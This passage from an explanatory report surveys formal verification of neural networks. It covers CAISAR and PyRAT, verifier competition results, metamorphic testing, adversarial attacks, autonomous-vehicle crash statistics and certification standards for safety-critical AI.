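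In another experiment, CAISAR translated a support vector machine for handwritten digits into a neural network and passed it to PyRAT. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. On ten local robustness properties, PyRAT's results all matched those of SAVer, a tool made for such classifiers. PyRAT took about 20 seconds for each property and SAVer about 45 milliseconds, a ratio of about 450, though the paper describes it as roughly two orders of magnitude. However, PyRAT can also handle other properties, whereas SAVer checks only robustness and no longer seems to be in active development.

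### Robustness where the network is confident

Three members of the CAISAR team, not including Chihani, have worked on a global property that a useful classifier can satisfy. Ardouin, Alberti and Girard-Satabin (2026), in *La confiance avec le contrôle*, require robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold κ:

for all x and x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i and conf(f(x)) > κ, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

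Confidence here is the largest of the network's scores after they are converted into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 7.8, 4.2 and 1.3 become 0.972, 0.027 and 0.001, so the confidence is 0.972. The blending argument no longer rules the property out, because the two classes tie where the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", and confidence there can be at most 0.5. The property can hold if confidence stays at or below κ everywhere within ε of such a boundary.

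Since the formula compares two runs of one network, CAISAR builds a larger network containing two copies. Ardouin and colleagues tested the method on an industrial network with 7 inputs, 5 classes and only 1,630 parameters, using ε = 0.001 and a two-hour limit. PyRAT proved the property in 38 seconds for κ = 0.999, in about 25 minutes for κ = 0.9 and in 71 minutes for κ = 0.8. It timed out at 0.7 and 0.33, and found a counterexample within half a minute at 0.32. Maraboupy timed out at every threshold. A proof at one threshold covers all higher ones, and a counterexample rules out all lower ones, so the lowest threshold at which this network is robust lies between 0.32 and 0.8.

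This improves on local robustness because the proof covers every input in the stated range, not only those near test examples. It still does not show that confident answers are correct, since a network that always gives the same answer with high confidence would pass.

### The present limits of scale

VNN-COMP gives the best view of what verifiers can handle, since its organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. PyRAT came third in 2023, second in 2024 and third in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it settled 2,092 problems in the main track, against 2,575 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2026. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. (A second PyRAT paper, which appeared in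 October 2025 and which Ardouin and colleagues cite, does list Chihani as an author.)

The best tool for a given property is not always the one ranked highest. Nnenum did best on ACAS Xu in the CAISAR experiments but came sixth in the 2025 competition and eleventh in 2026. This supports the argument *CAISAR* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2022) gives for building the platform, which is that verifiers together can cover more properties than any one of them alone.

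The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. At least 2,055 of these problems concern whether a classifier gives the same answer for inputs close to a given image or sentence. The rest are more varied and include problems about controller stability, power grid limits and predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. The criticism that the field mostly proves local robustness is therefore still partly valid, but less so than it once was.

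Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer image classifiers, which use the design behind large language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the benchmark's designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even networks trained for robustness can take a long time to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems about such networks, and on 14% of those for one wide network.

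GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than two million times as many as the competition's transformer classifiers. One of the competition's benchmarks covers language. Its sentences ask whether a chatbot is human or request medical advice. A language model converts each sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box that contains these lists. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces its inputs. A rewording that nobody generated may also fall outside the box.

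### The comparison with software verification

Alberti and colleagues expect machine learning verification to develop as software verification did. Early tools for verifying software proved simple properties. Later platforms such as Why3 accepted higher-level properties, broke them into smaller ones and sent these to specialised solvers. They think machine learning verification has completed the first stage, and CAISAR is meant to be a platform of the second kind.

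Later events partly support the forecast. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one property and nonlinear calculations, which removes much of the limitation that CAISAR was built to work around. Girard-Satabin, who co-wrote the CAISAR paper, helped organise that year's competition. Four of the competition's benchmarks, with 200 problems in all, exist only in the new format. All four were in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track.

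A mature field can still focus on simple properties. SV-COMP (2026), the fifteenth competition for software verifiers, still has a category for memory safety, which means roughly that a program never uses memory it shouldn't. Like local robustness, memory safety can be specified without knowing what the program is for. But a proof of memory safety can cover every run of a program, while a proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near one given input.

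The comparison is weakest where it depends on breaking a problem into parts. Programmers write software as functions, each with a task that a specification can describe, so a platform can verify them one at a time. Training does not produce such parts, and nobody can say what a given neuron in the middle of a network should compute. CAISAR's technique for complex properties does the opposite and merges everything into one larger network, and on ACAS Xu, PyRAT could no longer complete most of its proofs as a result.

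In the first CAISAR paper, Alberti and colleagues also found limits to the comparison when they tried EVA, the Frama-C plug-in that analyses C programs by abstract interpretation, on simple properties of networks. EVA scaled so poorly that a basic Python tool made for networks soon outperformed it. They concluded that networks and C programs pose different verification problems and that a specialised platform would be better. Why3's specification language and proof management system could be reused for machine learning, but analysing the network itself required new tools. A problem can still be split between components, such as perception and reasoning, if someone can specify what each component must pass to the next.

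## Proof, testing and the approval of critical systems

When nobody can write the specification, or a verifier runs out of time, a manufacturer must rely on tests. In the first version of *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that tests can "at best, yield statistical bounds on the absence of failures". A road test shows only how a car handles the situations it meets during the test, and dangerous situations are rare and vary enormously. They cite a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. A test designer would be unlikely to anticipate that combination.

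### What failure-free trials establish

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 3/n, that probability is e^(−3), or about 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. An engineer who sees n trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000.

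Aviation regulators usually want failures that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a trial, n must be 3 billion, which is about 340,000 years of operation. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the testing time to 54 years.

Even then, the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same. Hours driven in sunshine are weak evidence of how a car will drive in snow, and engineers who retrain a network have to argue that the earlier hours are still evidence about the new version.

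A proof covers every input in its set, however rare, so it avoids this arithmetic. Girard-Satabin and colleagues still describe proof as "an additional layer of trust", not a replacement for road tests.

### The case for testing

Human drivers crash far more often than once in a billion hours, so it takes much less driving to show that a car is safer than they are. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

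The pedestrian figure relates to the requirement that nobody can write as a formula over images. Waymo could count injured pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The count also reflects how the whole car performs in real traffic, including its cameras, software and brakes, whereas a proof about a network covers one component.

Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people usually report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 driverless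 crashes, so the figure for a single city can rest on few crashes.

An average can also hide a specific danger. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so injury statistics would not include these events. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company's cars had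 driven on California highways for years before it offered public freeway rides.

As Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out, a good overall record does not establish how a car will behave in one particular situation. Proof could not easily have established this either, because the property "never enter an active construction zone" needs a definition of a construction zone in sensor data, which is as hard to write as the definition of a pedestrian.

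Waymo does not treat its crash record as sufficient either. Before releasing a new version, it uses a safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the crash figures help it check whether that process worked.

### Metamorphic testing

Chihani's team develops testing tools as well as verifiers. SAIF's stated goal is to rethink decades of work in formal methods for machine learning, but Chihani says CEA's tasks in the project also include generating synthetic data and working on monitoring and fail-safe procedures.

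The team's main testing tool is AIMOS, which performs metamorphic testing. It checks a model against rules for how the answer should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Chihani gives changes in brightness, blur and symmetry as examples. Unlike ordinary testing, this doesn't require the correct answer for each input. The user states the rules for the conditions in which the model will work, and AIMOS generates test inputs and measures how often the rules hold. AIMOS works on any kind of model because it only has to run the model. The paper *AIMOS* (Lemesle, Varasse and colleagues, 2023), which Chihani co-wrote, presents an industrial application of the tool.

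For example, AIMOS can test ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks, by mirroring a scene. Suppose an intruder approaches from 30 degrees to the left and a network advises a weak right turn. AIMOS can reverse the angles and keep the distance and speeds the same. The network should now advise a weak left turn. If it advises anything else, it is wrong in at least one of the two scenes, and the tester can detect the error without knowing in which scene it occurred.

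CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports such a test on 45 ACAS Xu networks, a case that Airbus supplied. Forty-two networks were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. If stability means the share of tests passed, a network could break the symmetry in nearly one test in 20 and still be among the 42. CEA-List does not report how many of the failures would have led to dangerous advice.

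A network can also pass every symmetry test and be useless. One that always outputs "clear of conflict" passes because that output is the same when left and right are swapped, just as a constant classifier passes every check of local robustness. AIMOS also checks only the inputs it generates. To cover all possible inputs, a verifier would have to analyse two linked copies of the network, as CAISAR does for other properties that compare two runs, and this takes far longer. A sensible engineer would therefore run the metamorphic test first and attempt a proof only if the test found no violations.

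### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Every proof holds only for inputs in the set X, and it doesn't check whether the next camera image is in X. Another of the team's tools, PARTICUL, can give some evidence of this while the system runs. It learns, without labels, to detect parts that recur in a set of images, and it attaches to an existing network without retraining it. Trained on pictures of cars, for instance, it might learn to find wheels and headlights. If it finds none of the usual parts in a new image that the network classifies as a car, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the system can switch to a fallback. Chihani lists this use as "interpretable" detection, since an engineer can see which parts were missing.

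However, PARTICUL is itself a learned component and can make mistakes. An unfamiliar scene, such as a car lying on its side, may be full of familiar parts, such as visible wheels. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reduces the risk that a system will operate outside the conditions of its proof, but does not remove it.

### When to attack and when to prove

*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, a 2024 paper Chihani co-wrote with Khedher, Awadid and others, recommends that manufacturers combine these methods in three stages. The manufacturer first tries to prove that the network is robust. If the network is too complex or has too many inputs for that, the manufacturer tests it with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that cause an error. If an attack succeeds, the manufacturer strengthens the network, for example by training it on copies of the data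 with added noise.

The paper is not consistent about whether attacks or proofs should come first. Its section on testing recommends starting with attacks, because it is too early to attempt a proof on a network that attacks can already defeat. That order makes more sense, since an attack usually takes much less work than a proof, and one successful attack shows that the network lacks the property to be proved.

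The simplest attack in the paper uses the network's parameters to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. A stronger version takes many such steps and keeps the result within the permitted distance ε of the original. Both are white-box attacks, which require full access to the network, and the paper recommends them for finding weaknesses during development. Black-box attacks imitate an outsider who can see only the network's answers. They can take many more runs. The most direct way to estimate each pixel's effect needs two runs per pixel, or 1,568 for a 28-by-28 image.

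Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. In PyRAT's experiment on 100 photographs, an evaluator who only looked for counterexamples would have found none for 88 of them, but PyRAT could prove only 32 robust. Some defences make failed attacks even weaker evidence. Gradient masking, which Khedher and colleagues list, hides the information that many white-box attacks need. Those attacks can then fail even though the network still errs on the same inputs, so the manufacturer should repeat the evaluation with black-box attacks and, where possible, a proof.

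The three stages are a proposal without results, and Khedher and colleagues leave trials on real industrial systems to future work. They add that methods for time series, such as sensor readings over several hours, are not advanced enough.

### Is formal verification oversold?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library that generates random inputs and checks whether stated properties hold, much as AIMOS does for AI models. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), where he gave his personal views, he argued that many papers overstate what proof can do for AI safety. He still wants formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio.

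His first objection is that the models are too large. Even a model he calls "very small", with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verifiers can usefully handle. Evidence from the verification competitions supports this, since even their largest network is much smaller. But the objection hardly affects the small networks on which Chihani's team has had the most success, such as the mooring-line detector.

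Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof is irrelevant to the actual model if it treats a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. This objection applies to PyRAT's proofs on photographs, which don't account for rounding. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because rounding errors are usually tiny and a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold.

Like Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds objects that Guaranteed Safe AI depends on how well its world model matches reality. CAMUS depends on its simulator in the same way. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Proof and threat modelling compete less than he suggests, because engineers need such a list to decide which properties are worth proving.

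The rest of the talk concerns much more ambitious proposals. Hatfield-Dodds rejects a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also doubts that developers could avoid the risks of general-purpose AI by using AI only to write verified software, because such software would be worse than machine learning at many tasks and because a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. These arguments do not count against the work of Chihani and his co-authors, which addresses narrower problems such as collision advice and weld inspection.

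### What approval requires

An authority that approves a critical system has to judge the whole system. *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance*, a white paper from the French aerospace and defence company Thales, explains that safety and reliability can be specified and assessed only at that level. The developer analyses the hazards, describes all foreseeable operating conditions, including rare combinations, and derives requirements for the AI component, such as a limit on its worst credible error.

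A single wrong answer need not cause an accident if the system has a backup. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 1,000, and a radar that fails independently also misses one in 1,000. Together they miss one in a million. The calculation is wrong if the same conditions can make both miss an obstacle, so the developer has to justify the claim that they fail independently.

Proof is useful for requirements on the component. Testing finds the worst error among the inputs tried, while abstract interpretation can bound the worst error over a whole range of inputs if somebody can state the correct output. Abstract interpretation therefore suits a network that replaces a known formula or table much better than one that interprets images.

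Thales describes development as a W, or two V-shaped cycles in a row. In the first, engineers specify, train and verify a model on their own computers. In the second, they implement it on the hardware that will run it. They may shrink the model by removing connections or storing its parameters less precisely. A proof about the original does not automatically apply to the smaller version, so they must either repeat the proof for that version or prove that the two always give nearly the same output. CAISAR can express such a comparison, but every verifier timed out on the example in its paper.

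For machine learning, Thales lists simulations, tests of normal and extreme cases, scenario tests, an analysis of how explainable the model is, and a check that the tests cover the operating conditions. It mentions formal methods for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules.

### Where the standards stand

Several newer standards give proof a larger role. The 2025 review *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that three documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. The review also describes a procedure in which a safety engineer sets a general requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a formal methods specialist encodes that limit for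 a verifier. The three often have to repeat this several times, partly because they use different technical languages.

The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, is further behind. Its functional safety standard, IEC 61511, did not cover neural networks in safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. It therefore had no provision for how proving a property of such a network would count towards approval.

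In aviation, EUROCAE's working group WG-114, which Thales and Airbus co-chair, is working with SAE's committee G-34 on guidelines for certifying AI. For conventional aviation software, DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, already allows developers to use proofs as part of their evidence but does not require them to. Khedher and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that safety standards mandate formal methods for such software.

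### Industrial use and claims about certification

The team's tools have reached industry mainly through Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI. Renault used AIMOS to compare models that inspect photographs of rear-axle welds. The tool varied the focus and exposure of the images and ranked the models by how stable their answers were. Renault then planned to add it to its quality control process. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* reports that CAISAR has also been tried on Renault's welds, and that the CEA-led DeepGreen programme will apply it to networks embedded in devices. The energy engineering company Technip Energies asked CEA-List to help validate its networks, and the two organisations have developed PyRAT together. CEA-List mentions no regulator that has approved a system because of these tools.

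Chihani has published few statements about certification, all with co-authors. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that manufacturers must give regulators, contractors and users reasons to trust a critical system, and they offer proof as one such reason. Khedher and colleagues go further, calling formal evaluation of robustness important for regulatory approval and suggesting that it helps ensure a system can handle unexpected scenarios. A proof of local robustness supports this claim only for small changes to known inputs. Neither group claims that a proof is enough for approval.

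CEA List makes stronger claims as an institution. In the headline of its 2022 announcement about PyRAT, it promises "reliable" neural networks, "guaranteed", and in the text it says it developed the tool to ensure that networks are robust enough for critical systems. Whether a proved property makes a network robust enough depends on the hazard analysis, the operating conditions and the rest of the system, none of which PyRAT examines. Michele Alberti, a CEA List engineer who works on CAISAR, more cautiously describes that platform as a way to "improve the level of trust in AI".
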